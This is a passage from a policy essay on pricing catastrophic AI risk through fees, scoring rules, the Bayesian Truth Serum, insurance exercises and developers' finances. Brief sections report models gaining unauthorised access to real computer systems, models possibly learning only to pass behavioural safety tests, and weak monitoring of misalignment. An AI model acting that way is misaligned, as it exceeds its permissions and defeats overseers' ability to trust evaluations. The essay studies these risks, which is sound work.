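Weitzman avoids an infinite answer by limiting how much society would pay to prevent the end of civilisation, much as the value of a statistical life limits what it pays to prevent one death. A regulator could do the same by treating $82 quadrillion as the largest possible loss. The expected harm in the example with tenfold steps would then be about $12 billion, but it would be about $570 billion if a tenfold larger loss were only about three times less likely, instead of ten times.

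The choice of limit can matter as much as the shape of the tail. By Kent's rough estimate, counting future generations makes extinction about 10 million times worse. Raising the limit by that factor would increase the $12 billion to about $28 billion, and the $570 billion to about $1.8 quadrillion. A limit keeps the stake finite despite Weitzman's argument, but choosing that limit is partly an ethical decision.

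### Charging too little and charging too much

Whether it is worse to charge too little or too much depends on how the developer responds.

Undercharging can do much more damage when it affects safety spending. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and every extra $230 million a year a developer spends on safety divides the risk by ten. Reducing the risk to 1 in 10,000 is then worth the money, and the expected harm at that level is $100 million a year.

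- If the regulator charges a tenth of the right fee at every level of risk, the developer stops at a risk of 1 in 1,000. It saves $230 million, but the expected harm rises by $900 million, so society loses $670 million.
- If the regulator charges ten times the right fee, the developer continues to 1 in 100,000. It spends another $230 million to reduce the expected harm by $90 million, so society loses $140 million.

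The result depends on how well safety spending works. If doubling the spending only halved the risk, the two mistakes would cost the same.

Overcharging can be worse than undercharging when the fee determines whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a project imposes $1 billion of expected harm. A $100 million fee would allow it even if it was worth only $200 million, for a net loss of $800 million. A $10 billion fee would block it even if it was worth $5 billion, forgoing a net gain of $4 billion. Kent accepts that excessive caution can forgo benefits in this way, since a forbidden experiment might have led to a discovery that saved many lives.

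A fee that is too high is usually easier to correct than one that is too low. The regulator can lower it the following year, and the project may only be delayed, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. This advantage disappears if the developer moves to a country that charges nothing, because the danger remains and the regulator can no longer see it.

Uncertainty about p alone doesn't justify adding a margin to the mean. The mean already includes the chance that the risk is much higher than it seems, which is why it can be 14 times the median. A regulator that took the top of the range and added a margin for uncertainty would count the same uncertainty twice. If a society wants to pay extra to avoid gambling with its survival, the regulator should add that amount openly to the fee without changing the estimate of p.

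## Who would estimate the probability, and would they report it truthfully?

The developer usually knows more than anyone about how dangerous its system is, but it pays a smaller fee if it reports a lower risk. If it persuaded the regulator that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, it would save $900 million on the fee.

A developer can also underestimate the risk honestly, since the fastest companies are likely to be the overconfident ones. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, compare this to a "winner's curse". A regulator therefore needs estimates from people other than the developer, and everyone who gives an estimate needs a reason to be honest.

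### Why ordinary scoring fails

The usual way to reward honest forecasts is to score them against what happens. One common method, the Brier score, charges a forecaster the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports f expects a penalty of:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

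The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), so the average penalty is smallest when f equals p. But when the probabilities are tiny, lying adds almost nothing to the penalty. If p is 1 in 1,000 and f is 1 in 10,000, the lie adds an average of 0.0009², less than one-millionth of the maximum penalty. If the maximum penalty were $1 million, this lie would cost 81 cents on average. The maximum would have to exceed $1.1 quadrillion to outweigh the $900 million saving.

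Logarithmic scoring, which charges forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, punishes low forecasts more severely. At $1 million a point, the same lie would cost about $1,400 on average. The liar would do $900 better in every year without a catastrophe and $2.3 million worse in a year with one. The penalty for lying therefore comes due only after a catastrophe, and a bankrupt developer might never pay it. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to collect, so the most profitable forecast is zero whatever the forecaster believes.

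A regulator could score forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, but skill at those may not carry over to forecasting catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-term questions but disagreed widely about the probability of catastrophe.

### Trout's indemnity programme

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a survey that rewards honest answers without waiting for a disaster. The survey is part of a mandatory programme in which the US government would charge AI developers a fee for each training run and indemnify them against disasters too large for private insurers.

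The programme would cover every developer that trains a model above a certain level of *effective compute*. This is the number of calculations in the training run, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and surveyed experts would estimate how likely each one is. These estimates would determine the fee for each level of effective compute.

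The experts would include the developers, and could include insurers and government agencies that had no conflict of interest. The government would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. A developer would have to take part in the latest survey before training a new frontier model, and might get a small discount for answering several in a row.

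Trout criticises the indemnity fees that the United States charged nuclear power plants, which were a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number. Once an operator had chosen the size of its plant, extra care could not lower the fee. But Trout's sample survey question is only about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute, so a fee based on the answer would have the same flaw. For the fee to reward safety work, the survey would also have to cover particular developers or safeguards, and few outsiders would know enough to answer.

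Part of the revenue would pay for safety research. Developers may underfund such research because their competitors benefit from it too, so Trout proposes that the government match their contributions using a formula called quadratic financing. Under this formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $16 million, the project gets $16 million. If four developers give $4 million each, it gets $64 million, of which the government pays $48 million.

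Trout acknowledges that a government could not compensate anyone after an extinction either. For that risk, the programme is only a tax, and it is useful only if the fee is accurate enough to change what developers do.

### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004. The rule compares respondents' answers with one another instead of with the outcome. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. The rule rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

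This can reward honesty because people's own views affect what they expect others to think. An engineer who has seen a model deceive its operators has some reason to believe other engineers have too, and will therefore expect the answer "high risk" to be more common than the whole group predicts.

Suppose 100 experts must say whether a planned training run is high-risk or low-risk. They all start out thinking it is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous, 40 of them will see warning signs, and if it is safe, only 10 will. An expert who sees warning signs thinks there is an 80% chance that the run is dangerous, and predicts that 34% of the group will answer "high-risk". An expert who sees none thinks the chance is 40%, and predicts 22%.

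If the run is in fact dangerous and everyone is honest, the scoring goes as follows:

1. The surveyor counts the answers. 40% are "high risk" and 60% are "low risk".
2. The surveyor takes the geometric mean of the predictions for each answer. This is 26.2% for "high risk" and 73.0% for "low risk".
3. Each expert gets an *information score*, which is the natural logarithm of the actual share for their answer divided by the mean prediction. For "high risk" this is ln(40/26.2), or 0.42. For "low risk" it is ln(60/73.0), or −0.20.
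4. Each expert also gets a *prediction score*. For each answer, the surveyor multiplies the actual share by ln(the expert's predicted share / the actual share), then adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less.
5. The surveyor adds the two scores, after giving the prediction score whatever weight the survey's designer has chosen. The weight here is 1.

| What the expert saw | Answer | Predicted share for "high risk" | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
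|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | High risk | 34% | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| No warning signs | Low risk | 22% | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |

The experts don't know in advance whether the run is dangerous. If it were safe, only ten would answer "high risk", and that answer would have an information score of −0.83. An expert who saw warning signs therefore expects this score from an honest answer:

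0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17

Answering "low risk" would give the same expert an expected score of about −0.12. An expert who saw no warning signs expects to score 0.02 by answering honestly and −0.33 by lying. So each expert does best by being honest if the others are honest and nobody has another reason to lie.

Prelec's proof also assumes a very large group whose members would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence. AI experts probably don't meet that condition, given how widely their published estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ. Even when the rule works perfectly, it only gets people to say what they believe, so if they share a mistaken belief, the fee will be wrong too.

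### Lying, collusion and the honest majority

A developer has another reason to lie, because its answer affects the fee. Suppose the fee is based on the average of the 100 answers, with "high risk" counted as 1 in 1,000 and "low risk" as 1 in 10,000. By changing its answer from high to low, a developer would reduce the fee for a $1 trillion risk by $9 million and lose about 0.3 points. It would be better off answering honestly only if each point were worth more than $30 million.

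One of Trout's remedies is to make the payouts much larger. A large developer could cope with scores worth $30 million a point, but a university researcher could not, so only the developers' payouts should be that large. Trout's other remedy is to ignore a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. The developer would then have no direct reason to understate the risk, but it could raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating it. Trout sees this as a useful obstacle to collusion, because if developers agreed to give low estimates, each would be tempted to break the agreement. But exaggeration is also dishonest, and the payouts would have to be large enough to prevent it.

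Collusion can defeat the rule even when most people are honest. In the example, suppose 20 of the 40 experts who saw warning signs secretly agree to answer "low risk", and everyone's predictions stay the same. Now only 20% answer "high risk", below the predicted 26.2%. The information score for "high risk" falls from 0.42 to −0.27, and the score for "low risk" rises from −0.20 to 0.09. The liars now score higher than the 20 experts who reported the danger, even though 80 of the 100 experts answered honestly.

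Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and make sure the vast majority of respondents were independent experts. The proposal would also bar participants from surveying other experts shortly before the government did, because the rule depends on people predicting the answers from their own information. Regularly published surveys of AI experts could cause the same problem.

Finding enough independent experts could be difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading AI researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. Researchers without such ties are less likely to have seen the relevant evidence.

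### Tests on human respondents

Experiments suggest that the Bayesian Truth Serum can make people more honest. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), which Trout cites, Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people whether they recognised items such as brand names and scientific terms. A third of the items didn't exist. People whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer fake items than a control group did, even when the researchers gave them a reason to exaggerate.

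Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the rule in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some respondents that honest answers would increase a donation to a charity the respondents chose. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% in the control group.

These results are encouraging, but the respondents were reporting what they recognised or had done, which they knew better than anyone. An AI expert would have to judge the probability of something that has never happened, and a developer might have many millions of dollars at stake. Trout also says the rule needs more testing.

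### Regulators, insurers and markets

A regulator could build its own risk model instead, but it would still depend on evidence from the developers, and there is no established way to turn that evidence into a probability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results from behavioural tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to pass them.

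Insurers have a stronger reason to be accurate, because they lose money if they charge too little. Weil uses this argument to favor compulsory insurance over safety audits, in which developers would choose and pay their own auditors. But insurers don't yet have records of how often AI losses occur or how large they are. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from CSIS, proposes a national database of AI incidents to fill this gap. EconoFact, an economics website, cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover for emerging AI risks as it might need.

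An insurer's quote also doesn't directly reveal its estimate of p. A policy that pays $10 billion after an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance has an expected payout of $10 million. If the insurer quotes $30 million, it may think the chance is 3 in 1,000, or it may be charging extra for uncertainty and the cost of capital. And a policy that pays at most $10 billion gives the insurer no reason to work out whether the damage would be $100 billion or $10 trillion.

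Market prices have similar problems. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes tying the returns on catastrophe bonds to an independent index of each developer's safety, but someone would still have to compile the index.

### A compulsory pricing exercise

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argue that the government could make insurers study AI disasters before any occur. They model this idea on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which insurers and the government share the losses from large terrorist attacks. Since 2016, the Treasury has run an annual "data call", which now requires insurers to estimate what an imaginary attack would cost them and the government.

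In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel over several data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury specifies the crash site, the kinds of buildings affected and how quickly the cloud service recovers. Insurers then estimate the losses, including property damage and disability claims, and a contractor combines the answers so that the Treasury never sees an individual company's figures.

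All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. By one estimate, more than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a similar exercise by Lloyd's of London in 2023. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

The same exercise for AI would help estimate L, but not p. The Treasury asks what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. In one scenario involving nuclear power plants, modelled losses exceeded $240 billion, but the exercise doesn't show whether to multiply that by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Insurers estimate only the losses that policies cover, so their totals would also leave out much of the harm to society.

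Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster could be global and could set off others, which would make it much harder to model than a bomb in one city. But they argue that some of its effects would resemble events insurers already study, such as cyberattacks. The exercise could supply the loss estimates for Trout's programme, and the expert survey could supply the probabilities.

### When evaluators agree on the answer but not the evidence

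Recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it would be to base a fee on a developer's own assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the expected harm from known *misalignment* (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) as "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, the overall rating for misalignment has risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

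Setting a fee would require a numerical probability instead of a verbal rating. For a $1 trillion loss, the fee would be $10 billion if "low" meant 1 in 100 and $1 million if it meant 1 in a million. Readers also can't tell from the words how much the risk increased when the rating moved from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them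 to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for a low estimate matters when setting a fee. If safeguards keep the risk down, a developer that improves them should pay less. If the model simply isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer should get little credit for its safeguards, and the fee should rise as models become more capable.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May about an earlier report, in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer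 in a staff survey as a negative answer.

Better access to evidence helps, but it doesn't settle the question. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

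Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. This would also make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

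### Charging for known risk

Like liability, a fee could discourage developers from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan considers this effect of liability especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. A fee could have a more immediate effect than liability, because an alarming test result could raise the fee before anyone was hurt.

The number of incidents a developer finds depends on how hard it looks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' behaviour and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some relevant records, and it found a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. If a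 regulator charged for each known incident, Anthropic would have paid more than an equally dangerous company that had stopped after the first search.

Whether a fee discourages testing depends on how much a developer pays if it hasn't tested its model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. The risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 91 in 10,000 with the flaw and 1 in 10,000 without it, so the mean risk is 1 in 1,000.

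- If the regulator charges only for known dangers, an untested developer pays $100 million. Testing brings a 10% chance that the fee will rise to $9.1 billion, so the developer is better off not looking.
- If the regulator charges for the mean risk, an untested developer pays $1 billion. A reliable test that finds no flaw reduces the fee to $100 million. If the test does find a flaw and the developer can repair it for $200 million, it still saves $700 million, minus the cost of the test.

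If the developer can't repair the flaw, the second rule leaves its expected fee at $1 billion whether it tests or not. A higher default, such as $2 billion, would make testing worthwhile even then. But it would also overcharge safe developers that had no good way to prove their safety, and could stop some worthwhile projects.

A developer might test in secret, publish a clean result and hide a bad one, because the $1 billion default is much cheaper than a $9.1 billion fee. The regulator could respond by making developers register tests in advance and report every result. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest similar rules for liability, under which legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or treat doing so as evidence of care. They also suggest strict liability, which would make records of negligence matter less in court. Under a fee, strict liability would not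 remove the incentive to hide bad results, because new evidence of danger would still raise the estimate.

The discount for a clean result should also depend on how reliable the test is. If the test in the example missed the flaw half the time, a clean result would still leave about a 5% chance that the flaw was there. The fee should then fall from $1 billion to about $574 million, not to $100 million.

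## Could frontier AI developers afford to pay the expected harm?

The richest AI developers could pay the expected harm of a $1 trillion catastrophe even if it was fairly likely, but none could pay the expected harm of human extinction unless its probability was at most a few in a million.

### What the developers have

The developer in the earlier examples had $10 billion. Anthropic had far more than that even before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on its prospectus, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a lower figure, $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) found that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash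 reserves at the end of June.

Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would bring the company's funds to about $212 billion, before fees and recent spending. The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). By early December its market value was $1.4 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Dina also gives a higher figure for the share sale, more than $100 billion.

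But Anthropic has already promised more than this to its suppliers. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing power, about $441 billion (70%) of which Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Williams thinks the company's yearly revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending.

Anthropic's revenue is still well short of that. It was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Tully calculates that the business generated about $3.45 billion in cash after capital spending. At that rate, Anthropic could pay about $7 billion a year without touching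 its reserves.

OpenAI would have to draw on its reserves to pay any fee. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that it is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. According to Dina, OpenAI is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and borrowing is expensive because the major credit agencies haven't rated it. Any fee would therefore come from its investors, at least until revenue catches up with costs. OpenAI expects revenue to triple in 2027, to about $105 billion.

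Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses. In mid-2025, Trout found that each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a market value in the low trillions. The French start-up Mistral was at the other extreme, with yearly revenue of about $30 million and a valuation of about $6 billion.

### The $20 billion test

Trout used these figures to assess which developers a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt. That is roughly the most commercial insurance a company can buy, by combining several policies worth a few billion dollars each. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would almost certainly survive, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably fail.

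The firms in between were harder to judge. Anthropic would probably have failed too, although it had the best chance of raising the money among the smaller start-ups. OpenAI's survival depended on whether its investors would invest more or rush to sell. Elon Musk's xAI looked safer because Musk was the richest person in the world and the company controlled a valuable supercomputer.

Anthropic could now easily afford a $20 billion liability. Its valuation in Trout's figures was about $60 billion, so the liability would have been a third of the company's value. It is now less than a sixth of the cash Anthropic held before its listing. xAI has become part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion from a share sale in June. OpenAI's position is still uncertain because the liability would equal the entire amount it is struggling to raise.

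Anthropic has also shown that it can survive a bill larger than the $1 billion risk fee in the running example. It agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

Passing Trout's test shows only that a company can pay for accidents at the upper limit of commercial insurance. A $1 trillion catastrophe is 50 times that limit, and Anthropic would be judgment-proof against it.

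### Break-even probabilities

A developer with available funds A can pay the expected harm pL if p is no higher than A/L. The table gives this break-even probability for five sums of money and the three reference losses. "Any" means the developer could pay the full loss.

| Available funds | $1 billion loss | $1 trillion loss | $82 quadrillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion (Mistral's whole value in mid-2025) | Any | 0.6% | 0.07 in a million |
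| $20 billion (the round OpenAI is trying to close) | Any | 2% | 0.24 in a million |
| $131 billion (Anthropic's cash before its listing) | Any | 13% | 1.6 in a million |
| $212 billion (the same plus $81.3 billion) | Any | 21% | 2.6 in a million |
| $1.4 trillion (Anthropic's market value) | Any | Any | 17 in a million |

Frontier AI developers could afford to pay the expected harm of a disaster on the scale of a national economy at any probability a regulator would be likely to tolerate. If the chance were 13% a year, the disaster itself would be a greater concern than the size of the fee.

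Extinction is different, as the charges that Extinction Bounties calculates for each probability show:

| Probability of extinction | Charge | Multiple of Anthropic's $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $82 billion | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $820 billion | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.2 trillion | 63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $82 trillion | 626 |
| 1 in 100 | $820 trillion | 6,260 |
| 1 in 10 | $8.2 quadrillion | 62,600 |

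Anthropic's cash would cover only the first row. The charge in the third row is three times the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The market value in the first of these tables is a better guide to whether a developer could afford a risk fee than to whether it could pay damages. A company can't spend its market value directly, but a fee falls due while the company is still healthy, so it could sell new shares to pay. After a catastrophe, that value could vanish just as the victims' claims arrived. Trout notes that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, who can leave for a competitor at any time because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

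Investors would buy those shares only if they expected the company to be worth something after paying all its future fees. If they want a return of 8% a year, a permanent fee of $1 billion a year reduces the company's $1.4 trillion value by $12.5 billion, or less than 1%. A permanent fee of $112 billion a year, which is the fee for extinction at a probability of about 1.4 in a million a year, would wipe out the entire value.

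### From a forecast for the century to a yearly charge

Most forecasts of extinction cover decades, so a regulator would have to convert them before charging a yearly fee. If P is the probability over T years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability is:

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

When P is small, this is close to P/T. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That is about 5 in 100,000 a year over the 74 years from 2026. Multiplying by $82 quadrillion gives a fee of about $4.2 trillion a year for the whole industry. The median expert gave a 3% chance, which would make the fee about $34 trillion a year, roughly the annual GDP of the United States.

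Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that rate. The lower of the two fees is nearly 40 times that annual revenue. Their entire revenue would cover a yearly extinction risk of about 1.3 in a million, or about 0.01% by 2100, which is at the bottom of the range of published estimates.

Spreading the risk evenly over the century is only a convenient assumption. If the whole 0.38% fell within the next 20 years, the fee would be about $16 trillion a year until 2046 and nothing afterwards. If today's models carried almost none of the risk, the fee would start low and rise as systems became more capable. A developer might then be able to pay at first but not later, when the risk was highest.

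The loss figure is also open to dispute, since it values every living person's life at the American figure. But even a tenth of that loss would mean a fee of about $420 billion a year, four times the two companies' combined revenue.

A deposit of the same size would be much easier to afford, because the developers would put up the money once and could renew it each year with the same funds. At a carrying cost of 8%, a $4.2 trillion deposit would cost the industry about $340 billion a year. The deposit would still be more than Anthropic and OpenAI are worth, so they could not post it alone. The developers would lose it only in an extinction, when money would mean nothing to them, which makes the deposit cheaper than the fee but also a weaker deterrent.

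The period covered matters much more for a deposit than for a yearly fee. A deposit for the whole century's risk would require developers to put up all 74 years of fees at the start. That would be about $312 trillion, more than twice what the world produces in a year.

The cost of maintaining a deposit also differs between developers. Anthropic could move idle cash into one at little cost if the holder invested it in the same safe assets, at least until its computing bills fell due. OpenAI would have to borrow without a credit rating or sell shares to reluctant investors. The same deposit would therefore cost OpenAI more, even if their systems were equally dangerous.

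### Dividing the charge among developers

If five developers split the $4.2 trillion equally, each would owe about $840 billion a year. Anthropic's $212 billion would last about three months.

An equal split would also give developers little reason to be safer, since one that reduced its own risk would receive only a fifth of the saving. Splitting the charge by revenue has a similar problem, because Anthropic would owe more than 60% of the combined charge for it and OpenAI, however good its safeguards were.

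Economists usually propose charging each developer for the risk it adds, but these charges may not add up to the total expected harm. Suppose two developers are each about to build the same dangerous system, and the yearly risk is 5 in 100,000 whether one or both go ahead. If either stopped, the risk would stay the same, so neither would pay anything, although together they impose about $4 trillion of expected harm a year.

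Racing can produce the opposite result, with developers charged for more than the total risk. Suppose each of two developers alone would create a risk of 1 in 100,000, but together they cut corners and create a risk of 5 in 100,000. Either one could reduce the risk by 4 in 100,000 by stopping. If each were charged for that reduction, together they would pay for a risk of 8 in 100,000, although the total is only 5 in 100,000.

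The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, avoids both problems by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could arrive. In the first example, a developer adds 5 in 100,000 to the risk if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. In the second example, it adds 1 in 100,000 if it comes first and 4 in 100,000 if it comes second. The average is 2.5 in 100,000 in both cases, so each developer would owe about $2 trillion. The shares add up to exactly the total owed, but a regulator would have to estimate the risk for every combination of developers, and even the total risk is disputed.

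### What an unaffordable charge means

If the charge is correct and a developer can't pay it, one conclusion is that the activity costs more than it is worth. A risk fee is meant to stop such activities. A factory that would go out of business if it paid for the damage from its smoke should close, and the size of the fee is not a reason to waive it. On this view, a fee of $4.2 trillion on an industry with about $100 billion in revenue is evidence that the industry should stop, or at least stop building the systems that carry the risk.

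The opposing argument is that revenue greatly understates what AI is worth to the public. Customers often gain far more from a product than they pay for it, and people who buy nothing from AI companies would still benefit if AI helped cure a disease. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefits of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If that share held for AI, an industry with $100 billion in yearly profits would produce about $4.5 trillion in yearly benefits, slightly more than the expected harm under the superforecasters' estimate of the risk.

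That comparison is generous to the developers, whose profits are far below $100 billion. Some of their revenue also comes from harmful uses. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. More importantly, the comparison should count only the benefits of taking the additional risk. If society could keep today's models and forgo only the next, more dangerous ones, most of the value of existing AI would be irrelevant to the decision.

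In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones shows that the extinction risk worth accepting for faster economic growth depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. If it loses value quickly, even an enormous increase in income justifies little risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money and could lose their lives. Medical progress makes a larger risk acceptable, because the benefit, like the possible loss, is in years of life.

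In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that someone who values their life at $10 million, as US agencies measure it, would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual US GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. By comparison, Jones calculates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

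His full model accounts for how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of output a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year. The country could easily afford this, but it is nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Jones's figures measure how much is worth spending to reduce the risk, whereas a risk fee is based on the risk that remains. If $300 billion of safety work a year halved an expected harm of $4.2 trillion, it would be an excellent investment, but the developers would still owe $2.1 trillion. A government that wanted the safety work done could pay for much of it from general taxes, without waiting until the developers could afford the full fee.

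The government could also reduce the bill while preserving the incentive to cut risk, by charging only for risk above a benchmark. Suppose a developer adds an extinction risk of 10 in a million a year, so the full fee is $820 billion. With a benchmark of 9 in a million, it would owe $82 billion, and would still save $82 billion by reducing its risk by one in a million. The fee would give developers no incentive to reduce risk below the benchmark unless the government paid them to do so. It would also no longer test whether the project should go ahead, because the developer would not be charged for $738 billion of the expected harm.

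### Small, open-weight and foreign developers

A $1 billion fee is about 1.5% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue and about 3% of the $35 billion that OpenAI expects for 2026. It is more than 30 times Mistral's revenue in mid-2025. Mistral's low revenue would not be a reason to exempt it if its systems imposed $1 billion of expected harm a year, because a small company can cause as large a disaster as a big one.

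Requiring the same deposit from every developer would be unfair and wasteful. A fixed deposit is harder on small companies because they have less spare cash, and some would have to sell themselves to a larger rival. A developer whose weaker models carry a hundredth of the risk should pay $10 million, which might be a heavy burden but would not necessarily force it to close.

Such concentration could help or hurt safety. When Texas made its drillers insure themselves, production moved to larger firms with better records. Having fewer AI developers might also reduce racing. But the remaining developers would have more power over prices and politics, and governments would be more likely to rescue them after a disaster, which would weaken their incentive to avoid one.

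Charging open-weight developers is a separate problem, because they publish the numbers that make up a trained model and anyone can then run or modify it. The developer can't withdraw the model later or make users keep its safeguards, so the risk continues however carefully the developer behaves afterwards. A company could escape a yearly fee by publishing a model and then closing, so the regulator would have to charge for all the future years when the model is released. If, for ten years, a release added a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 of a $1 trillion loss, the upfront fee would be $100 million, or somewhat less after discounting.

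These developers also have the strongest case that revenue understates their value, because many users pay them nothing. A fee of $100 million could prevent a release worth much more to the public. A grant for the public benefit could correct this, but the government would then have to estimate that benefit as well as the risk.

Any developer could try to avoid the fee by moving abroad. A fee of $1 billion a year would give Anthropic little reason to move, because moving would disrupt a business with about $68 billion in yearly revenue, and the company would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars under computing contracts it can't cancel. A fee of $840 billion a year would force it to leave or close. Fees based on extinction are therefore the most likely to drive development to countries that charge no fee, where safety rules might also be weaker.

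A country could reduce this problem by charging developers for access to its market instead of for development on its territory. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan, and those companies could collect the fee for the government. But the fee would not reach a foreign company that sold only in other markets or gave its model away, even though that model could still cause a catastrophe that reached the country.

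### Would much smaller penalties be enough?

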